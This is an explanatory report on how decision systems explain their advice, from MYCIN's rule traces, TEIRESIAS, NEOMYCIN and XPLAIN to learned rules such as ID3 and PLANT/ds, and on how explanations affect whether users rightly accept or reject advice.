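# How decision systems that learn from examples explain themselves, and what their users come to believe

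## What is an inductive decision system, and why should it explain itself?

An inductive decision system is a computer program that gives advice by applying a pattern it learned from examples rather than a procedure a person wrote. A bank might train one on records of past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and use it to score new applicants. A hospital might train one on past patients to estimate who is likely to die of pneumonia. The learned pattern may be a few readable rules, a branching tree of questions, or a neural network with many numerical weights.

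The older way to build an advice program is to write the procedure by hand. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, for tasks such as choosing antibiotics or diagnosing crop diseases. They came to expect these programs to explain their advice on request. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, made this a requirement. Under his definition, a program that decided well but could not explain itself in terms an expert could relate to might be valuable software, but it was not an expert system. The same expectation now applies to learned systems, where it is much harder to meet.

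### Written rules and learned rules

A soybean program from the University of Illinois allows a close comparison because it had one set of rules based on experts' descriptions and another learned from examples. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) described the program, PLANT/ds, which diagnosed 17 common diseases from 41 observations, such as the month, the rainfall and the state of the leaves. For the first set, plant pathologists described how they make a diagnosis, and the researchers turned those descriptions into formal rules. For the second, a learning program derived general rules from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed.

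To illustrate their notation, the researchers describe one of the diseases, purple seed stain, much as a person would: the month is September or October, the seeds are abnormal, and their discoloration is purple. The learned rule for the same disease has two alternative clauses. One lists eight conditions, including normal plant height, minor severity and purple seeds. The other lists only three, which are normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. It leaves out the purple color, and neither clause includes the month. Even so, the learned rules' first choice was right in 97.6% of 340 cases, compared with 71.8% for the pathologists' rules.

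The rule for purple seed stain leaves out purple, presumably because no other disease among the examples combined normal leaves with abnormal seeds of normal size, so the program could separate the cases without using colour. A pathologist would be unlikely to offer this fact about the collection of examples as a reason.

The arithmetic of learning makes the point clearer. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, explained a method called ID3 with a toy set of 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some activity and five unsuitable. Four attributes describe each morning: outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. The method first measures how mixed a group of *p* suitable and *n* unsuitable mornings is:

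I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

For nine and five this comes to 0.940 bits. ID3 then splits the mornings by each attribute in turn, takes the average mixture of the resulting groups, weighted by their size, and subtracts it from 0.940. Outlook reduces the mixture by 0.246 bits, humidity by 0.151, wind by 0.048 and temperature by 0.029. The tree starts with outlook only because its reduction is the largest. The method then repeats the calculation inside each group until every group contains one class. It uses no information about what the activity is, and Quinlan never names it. He also notes that many different trees usually fit the same examples equally well, and that he prefers simpler ones because they seem more likely to capture real structure.

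A written rule has an author who can explain it. A grower who doubts that mildew on the upper leaf surface points to powdery mildew can ask the pathologist who wrote the rule, and the pathologist can answer from the biology of the fungus. A rule induced from examples has no such author. Nobody chose it for a reason, because the pathologists who supplied the cases stated only which disease each plant had, and the programmers wrote a search procedure without knowing what rule it would find.

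This loss is easy to overstate, since builders turned to induction partly because experts were poor at stating their own rules. Quinlan reports that interviews typically yielded a few rules per working day, while a complex system might need hundreds or thousands. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh found that the more complex a skill was, the less of it an expert could put into words. So an expert who writes a rule can give a reason for it, but that reason may not be the one that guides the expert's own practice.

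An expert can also read a learned rule afterwards and approve it. Michie describes how the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen did this with learned rules about soybeans. In an earlier test on 376 new cases, Jacobsen's own rules were right 83% of the time and the learned rules more than 99%. He improved his own rules to 93%, then adopted the machine's rules as his reference material.

*Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, a critique by Bloomfield from the mid-1980s, argues that such approval is weaker assurance than it looks, because a rule can seem reasonable to an expert without being valid or being the rule the expert uses. Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease, a commercial program based on ID3, ten points on a plane, each marked according to whether it lay on the line where X equals Y. The program produced a tree that sorted all ten correctly by dividing the plane into "yes" and "no" regions,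 but the tree did not contain the obvious rule that X equals Y. It would classify a new point by the region it fell in, whether or not X equaled Y. Jacobsen, however, had better grounds than plausibility, because the learned rules had succeeded on plants outside the training set.

Even that kind of test can miss a dangerous rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A rule-learning program found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. But using the rule to decide whom to send home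 would have put those patients in danger, and more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the rule. People caught the error because they could read the rule and knew something about hospitals that it left out. The project then set aside its neural networks, which were more accurate but unreadable, because they had surely learned the asthma pattern too and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

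### Who needs the explanation

A bank's lending program has at least three audiences: the engineer who built it, the loan officer who uses its advice to make decisions, and the applicant. Preece (2017) observes that even in the days of MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, developers wanted help with debugging while users wanted assurance that they could trust the output.

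The applicant is in a different position from the engineer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) calls the applicant the decision subject, and points out that the explanation typically comes from the organisation that built the system and made the decision, whose interests may be opposed to the applicant's. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) lists questions that affected people might ask, such as whether a change in one factor would have changed the outcome, or why two similar-looking cases ended differently. An engineer instead wants to know where the error is and how to fix it.

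The loan officer has the narrower task of deciding whether to follow this piece of advice on this application. The rest of this report is mainly about this second audience, the person who receives advice and is free to overrule it.

### Five reasons for explaining

The demand that medical programs explain themselves owes much to *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making* (1973) by Gorry, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gorry's group had used decision theory to build a program that gave good advice on acute kidney failure, but he was dissatisfied with it. If experts were to use and improve such a program directly, he wrote, "it must be able to explain the reasons for its actions". He wanted explanations largely so that experts could find and correct the program's mistakes. The explanations therefore had to identify the facts and the steps of the deduction, in terms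 a physician could understand.

The MYCIN team read the paper and broadened its demand for explanation. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter published in 1984, they recall that explanation seemed necessary for a program's eventual users as well as its builders, both to make the program transparent and to encourage physicians to accept it. MYCIN could by then display the rules behind its questions and conclusions. Looking back, the team gave five overlapping reasons for wanting such explanations.

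The first reason for a system to explain itself is understanding. Builders need to know what knowledge it contains and how it reasons so that they can maintain it, and users need to know this to use it well. The second is debugging, because people assemble a set of rules piece by piece and have to find the faulty ones. The third is education, since users who feel that they learn something from a program are likely to come back to it. The fourth is acceptance, which means convincing potential users and managers that the system's conclusions are reasonable. The fifth is persuasion, which means convincing a user that a conclusion is correct. The team tied persuasion to responsibility, because a doctor who is morally and legally responsible for a treatment must understand why the program recommends it, and must sometimes be persuaded that it is appropriate.

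An explanation meant to persuade users or win their acceptance succeeds once they agree, even if the system is mistaken, whereas one meant for debugging fails if the fault stays hidden.

The soybean rules show how this could happen without any deception. Suppose a plant has a rare disease outside the 17 that PLANT/ds covers, and the disease leaves the foliage normal and the seeds full-sized but mouldy. The plant meets all three conditions of the short clause for purple seed stain, so the rule receives the highest possible score. An explanation that listed those conditions would be faithful, meaning it matched how the program reached its output, but it would also look exactly like the explanation of a correct diagnosis.

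The MYCIN team's account of acceptance has the same gap. They expected that users who understood how a system handled several test cases, and found the process reasonable, would be more likely to trust its conclusions on new cases. They were probably right, but whether that trust is deserved depends on how closely the new cases resemble the test cases, which cannot be determined from the test cases alone. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020), which reviews the purposes of explanations, also notes that the provider of an advice system may care most about whether people keep using it.

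### Trust, reliance and the four possible outcomes

To separate good explanations from merely convincing ones takes a few terms that everyday speech runs together.

A mental model is a user's own picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do and where it will fail. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) stress in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* that each person builds their own model from earlier experience and assumptions, so two users of the same program may have quite different ones.

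*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes trust as the attitude that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, so a nurse may have to rely on a program despite distrusting it, and a manager may trust a program but seldom consult it. From here on, acceptance means agreeing with or adopting a piece of advice, whether it is right or wrong. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the chance that the advice is right.

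Any single piece of advice then leads to one of four outcomes.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Justified acceptance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Justified rejection |

A count of how often people accept advice combines the times they accept correct advice with the times they accept wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis warn that when a system is highly accurate, people who follow all its recommendations will perform well even though they are only complying.

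The total number of correct decisions can be misleading because it can rise even when users get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a loan officer accepts 70% of both its right and its wrong advice. The officer makes 62 correct decisions, 56 by accepting right advice and 6 by rejecting wrong advice. If adding explanations raises both acceptance rates to 90%, the total rises to 74. But the officer now follows 18 wrong recommendations instead of 14, and would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting all the advice without reading it.

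*The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance. It cites users who hesitated to accept predictions from models substantially more accurate than people, even when the predictions came with explanations. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams answered quiz questions with help from two AI systems, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Teams missed 3.9% of the chances to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The rate of being misled rose above 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer.

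In the same experiment, the features of explanations that accompanied correct answers were not the ones people trusted. If this holds more widely, an explanation could persuade people without giving them any usable sign of whether the advice is sound. We therefore need to ask whether each kind of explanation, from a printed chain of rules to a paragraph by a language model, helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, or only makes them accept more of both.

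## How did the first expert systems explain their advice?

MYCIN explained its advice by displaying the rules it had used. A physician used a terminal to answer questions about a patient with an infection, such as where a sample came from and what the bacteria looked like under a microscope. The program then printed the likely organisms and recommended drugs. The physician could type WHY in response to any question, and could also ask their own questions in English.

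Specialists in infectious disease supplied the medical knowledge as separate if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. The explanations depended closely on how the team built those rules.

### Rules, goals and certainty factors

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, take Rule 009 as their example. It uses two laboratory findings. One is the Gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into positive and negative, and the other is the shape of the cells, which may be rods or spheres (cocci). In English, the rule states that if an organism is a Gram-negative coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. Inside the program the premise is a line of LISP, a programming language:

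`($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))`

The conclusion is another line:

`(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`

CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is considering, TALLY for the program's confidence in the premise, and 800 for a weight of 0.8, expressed in thousandths.

The program generated the English version of each rule. The team built all the rules from about 60 basic functions, such as SAME and CONCLUDE, and gave each function a template sentence with blanks. To print a rule, the program filled the blanks with the English names of the rule's terms. A specialist could add a rule without writing any text to explain it, and the English always matched the code.

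MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for rules that could settle it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* traces the start of a typical consultation. The top rule recommends treatment if the patient has an organism that requires it. To check that condition, the program looks up the relevant rules and finds that organisms associated with significant disease require treatment. It must then determine whether this organism is significant. Another rule makes an organism probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, such as the blood. No rule can determine where the sample came from, so the program asks the physician.

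Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, do this by calling each other. MONITOR checks a rule's conditions one at a time and drops the rule as soon as one fails. When a condition depends on a missing value, MONITOR calls FINDOUT, which either passes MONITOR every rule that could supply the value or asks the user. For laboratory results, FINDOUT asks the user first and tries the rules only if the user does not know. For conclusions that a clinician would also have to infer, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries the rules first. The system therefore asks nearly every question because a rule needs the answer.

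Medical rules are rarely certain, so MYCIN gave each rule and fact a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (definite). The program took the lowest factor among a rule's conditions as the factor for the whole premise, then multiplied it by the rule's own factor to get the factor for the conclusion. Suppose a rule with a factor of 0.8 requires an organism to be Gram-negative, a rod and aerobic, and these facts have factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The premise gets 0.6 and the conclusion 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The program treated a condition at 0.2 or below as failed.

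If a conclusion already stands at X and another rule supports it with a factor of Y, the new factor is:

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

With X = 0.48 and Y = 0.5, Z is 0.74. Each new piece of support closes part of the remaining gap to 1, and the order of the rules does not affect the result.

Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. At first the program subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total in its favor. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter on the project, gives a case in which eight or nine rules bring a conclusion to 0.999. One contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold, as if the program knew nothing. From about 1977 the program used a softer formula for two factors of opposite sign:

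Z = (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

This leaves the conclusion in the example at about 0.99.

These numbers appeared in every explanation, and they looked more exact than they were. A factor could combine the chance that an organism was present with the danger of missing it. For example, the rule that suggested *Pseudomonas* in burned patients carried extra weight because that organism is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A physician reading the rule could not tell how much of the number reflected likelihood and how much reflected danger.

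In 1979 Clancey and Cooper tested how much the exact values of the certainty factors mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to coarser scales. With steps of 0.2, the program named the same organisms in seven cases and recommended the same treatment in all ten. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 available, it named different organisms in nine cases but recommended a different treatment in only three. Ten cases is a small sample, and one drug often covers several organisms, but the result suggests that users checking the advice should have looked at the rules before the exact values. Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the method's limits in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and argued that belief networks, which are based on probability theory, overcome many of them.

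### Climbing the tree with WHY and HOW

During a consultation, MYCIN built a record that the team called the history tree. Each node was a goal, such as finding the identity of ORGANISM-1, the program's name for the first organism under discussion. The node listed any questions the program asked the user and the rules it tried, along with whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule needed a value the program did not have, finding that value became a new goal, with its own node below the node of the rule that needed it.

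In the example that Scott and colleagues print, the top goal is to identify ORGANISM-1. Rule 009 failed to do so, and Rule 003 succeeded. Rule 003 depended on the organism's category, the broad family it belongs to, so finding the category became a goal one level down. Rule 037 could help determine the category, but it depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could establish that, so the system asked the user in question 15, which is all the lowest node contains.

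The user answered question 15 by typing WHY. The program first expanded the word into the full question of why it mattered where the patient caught the infection. It then displayed the goal one step up the tree, which was to determine the organism's category, and the rule that connected the question to that goal. It had already established three of the rule's conditions: the organism was Gram-negative, a rod and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient had *not* caught the infection in hospital, the rule gave strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it was *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

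When the user typed WHY again, the program explained the next step up in its reasoning. The category would help determine the organism's identity through Rule 003. The program had already established that the blood sample came from a sterile source. If the organism matched members of the family in its growth with or without air, Rule 003 made each of them a likely identity (0.9).

HOW moves down the tree instead. Every line of the display had a number, and the user typed HOW 1.3 to find out how the program had established that the organism was facultative. The reply cited Rule 027, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. The user then typed HOW 1.1 to ask about the Gram stain, and the reply was "You said so", followed by the number of the question.

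That short reply could be the most useful line in the dialogue. A physician who had misread a laboratory report could follow the chain back to the mistake and use the CHANGE command to answer the question again. The explanation gave the physician a specific fact to check, which is a better basis for accepting or rejecting advice than a general impression that the program reasons well.

Climbing all the way up the tree could also be tedious. One rule stated only that a Gram-positive rod belongs to the category of Gram-positive rods. In *Explanation* (1980), Davis, who built the WHY and HOW commands, describes a way to take longer steps. He measured the information in a rule as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor, so a rule that is true by definition counts as zero. He scaled the distance from the current goal to the top of the tree to 10. In his example, typing WHY 4 covered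 about two-fifths of that distance and compressed three rules into one sentence that named only the starting point and the final goal. An EXPLAIN command restored the omitted steps. Davis concedes that the measure is rough, since certainty factors are not probabilities and a rule that is new to one user may be familiar to another.

### Answering questions in English

The WHY and HOW commands covered the chain of reasoning in progress. For anything else, the user could type a question during or after the consultation. MYCIN relied on the narrow vocabulary of infectious disease instead of analyzing grammar in depth, and it processed each question in five steps. Scott and colleagues illustrate these steps with a user who asks when the program decides that an organism is a contaminant.

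1. The program replaces words with standard synonyms from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, so "decide" becomes "conclude".
2. It compares the result with about 50 patterns. In this case they classify the question as a request for rules and split it into a part about premises and a part about conclusions.
3. It looks up which medical terms the words could refer to and gives each term a score.
4. It keeps the terms with the highest scores and turns them into a search, here for rules with any premise and a conclusion about contamination.
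5. It lists the rules that match, ten in this case, and prints the ones the user selects.

The program answered questions about a particular patient using small routines, each written for one type of question, which looked up the answer in the history tree. One user asked how the program had used the finding that ORGANISM-1 was facultative. The reply listed three rules that had used it, five that had failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but had failed for other reasons.

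A conclusion that the program did not reach is harder to explain, because there is no successful step to show. MYCIN found every rule that could have led to the conclusion and looked up what had blocked each one, so the tree had to keep failed rules. When a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, it found one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, Rule 033. It reported that the rule had failed at its second clause, which required a coccus. The user then asked why the organism could not be a coccus, and the program replied that it was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape.

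So a physician who suspected streptococcus could see which finding counted against it, and check it with the laboratory if it seemed doubtful. But the reply covered only rules that the program contained. If the specialists had never supplied a rule that fitted this patient, the list of blocked rules would have looked just as complete.

### From debugging command to repair tool

According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the explanation facility began as a RULE command that Shortliffe added to help him debug the system. It displayed the current rule in LISP. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realized that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question, so they wrote routines to translate the rules. Davis then joined the project, turned RULE into WHY, and added HOW and the history tree. Scott expanded the question answerer with Clancey's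 help, at first as a project for her master's degree. The main features were in place by late 1976, and physicians later told the team in a survey how much they valued explanations.

Davis returned the facility to its original purpose, but for medical experts instead of programmers. His program TEIRESIAS used the history tree to help a specialist find and repair a fault in MYCIN's rules. Davis (1979) follows one case from start to finish in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*. MYCIN had named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of a blood infection. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and named two others that should have been on the list.

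TEIRESIAS started with the organism that should not have appeared, because the developers had found that the cause of such an error often produces other errors too. It displayed Rule 184, which had suggested *Pseudomonas* partly because the organism's category was unknown. The expert approved the rule but replied that the category should have been identified as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have reached that conclusion, with stars around the clause that had blocked each one. One rule required the Gram stain to be unknown, and the other required the infection to have been caught in hospital. The expert judged that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, which left a missing rule as the only possible cause.

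The expert typed a new rule in ordinary English, and TEIRESIAS translated it into LISP and back again so that the expert could check it. The first translation was wrong, partly because the program had interpreted "infection" in two senses at once, and the expert corrected it. TEIRESIAS also compared the new rule with existing ones. Most rules that inferred category from the infection and the site of the sample also included where the organism had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposed adding a clause about the digestive tract, which the expert accepted. When the program reran the case, *Pseudomonas* disappeared, and because the category was now known, another rule succeeded and added the two missing organisms.

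The example shows how a trace can lead from a wrong answer to its cause, but it is weaker evidence that specialists could find the cause unaided. Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule, and the expert in the printed session is "Dr. Davis", so the person searching for the gap already knew where it was.

Correcting one case also does not show that the new rule is sound. In its final form, Rule 383 concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a sterile site and the organism entered through the digestive tract. Because the rule does not mention the Gram stain or the shape of the cells, it would also apply to an enterococcus, a Gram-positive coccus that lives in the gut and belongs to a different family. TEIRESIAS reran only the one patient's consultation, which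 could not expose this problem.

### Why the trace was faithful, and where it stopped

An explanation of this kind is a rule trace, a display of the rules that the program used in a case. Davis describes in *Explanation* how he built the facility that produced these traces. He first chose the smallest event that it would explain, one attempt to apply a rule. He then changed the part of MYCIN that applied the rules so that it recorded each attempt as it happened. A separate program read this record and presented it as a tree of goals. The English was generated from the same LISP code that MYCIN ran, so there was no separate account of the reasoning that could differ from the code. Barring a programming error, the facility could not attribute a conclusion to a rule that had not been used to reach it.

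Davis deliberately put accuracy above ease of understanding and ease of use. He reports being tempted to "dress things up just a bit" by hiding the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behavior, but he resisted because experts could not debug the program from a flattering account of what it did.

The guarantee covered the rules but not every other part of the program. The first eight or nine questions came from a fixed opening routine, so Davis had to write special replies for users who typed WHY at that stage. Some rules listed their conditions in an order meant to make the program pursue certain facts first, but the record did not include this purpose. The explanation program also had its own built-in description of how MYCIN worked, so a programmer who changed MYCIN's control procedure usually had to rewrite the explanation routines too, or the explanations could become wrong.

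A trace is also useful only if its steps make sense to the reader. According to Davis, MYCIN's rules made sense because experts had written them in medical terms and people commonly reason from "if" to "then". He doubted that a trace would work for a program that diagnosed patients by calculating probabilities with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. A trace of the arithmetic would be just as faithful, but a physician unfamiliar with Bayesian calculations would learn little from it at any level of detail.

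Even for MYCIN, several reasonable questions had no answer:

- **Why this question and not another, or why now?** As *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains, WHY had one fixed meaning. It asked which rule needed the answer and which goal that rule served.
- **Why this combination of drugs?** MYCIN tried to cover all the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects. Much of that calculation was in LISP code outside the rules, where Davis's method could not reach it. Clancey worked on moving it into rules for this reason.
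- **Do two organisms have the same identity?** The user had to ask about each organism separately and compare the replies.
- **What about the other one?** The program kept no track of the conversation, so every question had to name its subject in full.
- **Why is the rule true?** The program held the rule but not the medical reasoning behind it.

Davis illustrates the last of these with another question about hospital infection. When the user types WHY, the program displays a rule under which a Gram-negative, facultative rod caught in hospital is weak evidence (0.2) for *Pseudomonas*. A newcomer might want to know why hospitals matter. Certain bacteria are very common there, but nobody had put that fact into MYCIN.

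## Why was a printed chain of rules not enough?

MYCIN's rule traces did not explain why the rules were sound. Clancey learned how much this mattered in the late 1970s, when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules.

GUIDON could show a student that a rule applied to a patient, but not why the rule was true or why a good diagnostician would think of it at that moment. The plan had looked simple because MYCIN could already explain itself with WHY and HOW, and *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes it as a surprise that all this could do so little for a student.

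### What two rules left out

One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. Tetracycline accumulates in a child's growing bones and has the unwanted effect of permanently blackening the teeth. The rule leaves out these steps of the reasoning because they are the same for every child, so MYCIN could go straight from the patient's age to the advice.

The missing steps matter when a case is unusual. Suppose a young child has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the best treatment. A doctor who knows that the rule is there to prevent stained teeth can decide that treating the infection matters more, and break it. Without knowing the reason, the doctor cannot tell whether breaking the rule risks stained teeth or something fatal.

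Experts could not always supply the missing steps. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. It is also unclear where a justification should stop, since justifying the tetracycline rule leads within a few steps to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already accept. For the tetracycline rule, most readers are satisfied with the drug's effect on teeth.

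More reasoning lies behind the steroids rule, which Clancey (1981) prints in full in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. It applies to a patient with bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, when only circumstantial evidence is available. If the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

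Clancey separated the knowledge missing from this rule into support, structure and strategy. Support is the causal reason for the rule. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Structure is the set of categories that the rule fits into. Steroids are one of several things that can weaken a patient's defenses, and the three organisms are all Gram-negative rods, an unusual cause of meningitis. Strategy is the plan that leads someone to consider the rule, in this case looking for factors that widen the range of possible causes.

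Without this knowledge, a student has to learn each rule as an isolated fact. MYCIN had another rule that named the same three organisms when the patient's white blood cell count was low. Both rules depend on weakened defenses, but nothing in the program connected them.

Clancey wrote a small program to show what a better explanation would look like. It related each of MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defenses.

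Clancey decided against making MYCIN itself reason through these steps, because physicians can seldom confirm each step and often work out an organism's route only after they have identified it. They use the causal story to check that a diagnosis fits, and they fall back on it when they lose track of a problem.

### Why the questions came in that order

In one consultation about meningitis, MYCIN asked whether the patient had undergone neurosurgery, lived in a crowded environment, had a recent history of alcoholism or had caught the infection in hospital. It then asked about throat inflammation, ear infections, spleen removal and burns. A student could easily mistake this sequence of questions for a method of diagnosis.

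MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and Rule 543 steroids, so the program considered alcoholism first. Clancey calls this order "completely arbitrary". It had no medical reason that the WHY command could report.

The order of the conditions inside a rule was often deliberate, but the trace did not record its purpose. In the steroids rule, the condition about meningitis comes before the one about bacteria, so MYCIN settled the broader question first. Across the whole set of rules, this order made the program determine whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether it was bacterial, and only then which bacteria to treat. This strategy was sensible, but it was implicit in the order of the conditions and not stated anywhere.

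Other conditions only prevented pointless questions. The rule about alcoholism requires the patient to be over 17, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. A printed rule lists this age condition alongside the medical evidence without marking the difference.

Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept strategy in separate rules. MYCIN could already use "meta-rules" to decide which other rules to try first, but these were tied to particular diseases. One meta-rule, for pelvic abscesses, put rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules that mention Gram-positive rods. The rule did not include the principle behind this order, which is to consider common causes first.

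NEOMYCIN's strategy rules express such principles without naming a disease. One rule is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When bacterial meningitis is one of its hypotheses, the program looks up the organisms labeled as unusual causes, finds Gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and adds them to the list. A low white blood cell count would be evidence for Gram-negative rods, but NEOMYCIN first asks more broadly whether anything has weakened the patient's defenses, as a physician would.

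Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, credits Clancey's later explanation program with answering WHY and HOW questions about this strategy as well as about the medicine. The original authors had to spend many hours helping to work out what their own rules were for. NEOMYCIN still lacked the causal reasons behind its medical rules, so a student could find out why the program asked about steroids but not what steroids do to the body. It also could not explain the order that some of its strategy depended on.

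### How XPLAIN justified a dose of digitalis

Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), focused on these missing reasons. He worked with the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that helped doctors choose doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug is hard to prescribe because a toxic dose is only slightly larger than a useful one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it.

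The original program produced explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by low thyroid function, it printed that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping, and the explanation never plainly stated that the dose would go down. In informal trials in 1979, a user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing a dose. Swartout, not the program, had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

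The program lacked such reasons because it could calculate a dose without them. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had needed the medical reasons to write the code, but nobody had saved them. Swartout therefore had another program, the Writer, produce the advisor and record every decision it made while doing so.

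The Writer works from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains textbook facts about causes, but no instructions about what to do. For example, low blood potassium, high blood calcium and digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of parts other than its normal pacemaker to set the beat. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, which the model marks as dangerous.

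Instructions come from the domain principles, which are general methods with blanks to fill. In simplified form, the one for anticipating toxicity has three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Rationale:** look for a finding that causes a dangerous change which more of the drug would also cause.
- **Method:** if the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise, keep it the same.

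The Writer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. For this goal, it selects the principle above and compares the rationale with the domain model. Low potassium and high calcium both fit the pattern, so the Writer makes a copy of the method for each. These copies contain new goals, such as checking the potassium level and reducing the dose. The Writer continues to divide goals until only built-in operations such as multiplication remain, and these make up the finished advisor. The whole tree, from the general goal down to the arithmetic, is the refinement structure, and XPLAIN later reads its justifications from it.

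The Writer must also handle patients who have both low potassium and high calcium. It checks in the model that neither causes the other, because otherwise the advisor would reduce the dose twice for one problem. It also checks that having both is worse than having one. It applies the reductions in sequence only if both checks pass. In Swartout's example, the advisor multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 for high calcium, giving 0.20, and any further reduction would start from 0.20. Because each step multiplies the dose instead of subtracting from it, the result can never be negative.

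When the finished advisor asks for the patient's potassium level, the user can type "why?". XPLAIN finds the current step in the refinement structure, names the goal above it, puts the matching facts from the domain model into English, and then describes the action. The reply explains that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity, so the system will reduce the dose if it finds low potassium. If the user asks the same about calcium, the reply is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium. Labels in the domain principles mark steps that interest only programmers, and XPLAIN leaves these steps out of its explanations for physicians.

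The method also exposed a medical error. The old advisor had treated myxedema as a condition that, like low potassium, makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout rebuilt the program, myxedema failed the test requiring its effect to add to those of the other conditions. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug builds up in the body. The old trace had accurately shown the program's steps but contained no causal claim that anyone could check.

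The builder found this mistake, not a doctor using the advice. XPLAIN itself could not explain the tests for combining reductions, although Swartout accepted that a physician might want to know about them. It also could not indicate how much its advice mattered. If the advisor recommended a dose at two in the morning, XPLAIN could not add that a few hours' difference was unimportant and that the patient could sleep.

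A justification is only as good as the domain model. If someone had entered a false causal link, XPLAIN would have justified the resulting dose just as fluently. To show that the explanations were better, Swartout compared their text with what the old program printed. That comparison doesn't show whether justifications improve anyone's decisions, which later researchers studied with auditors.

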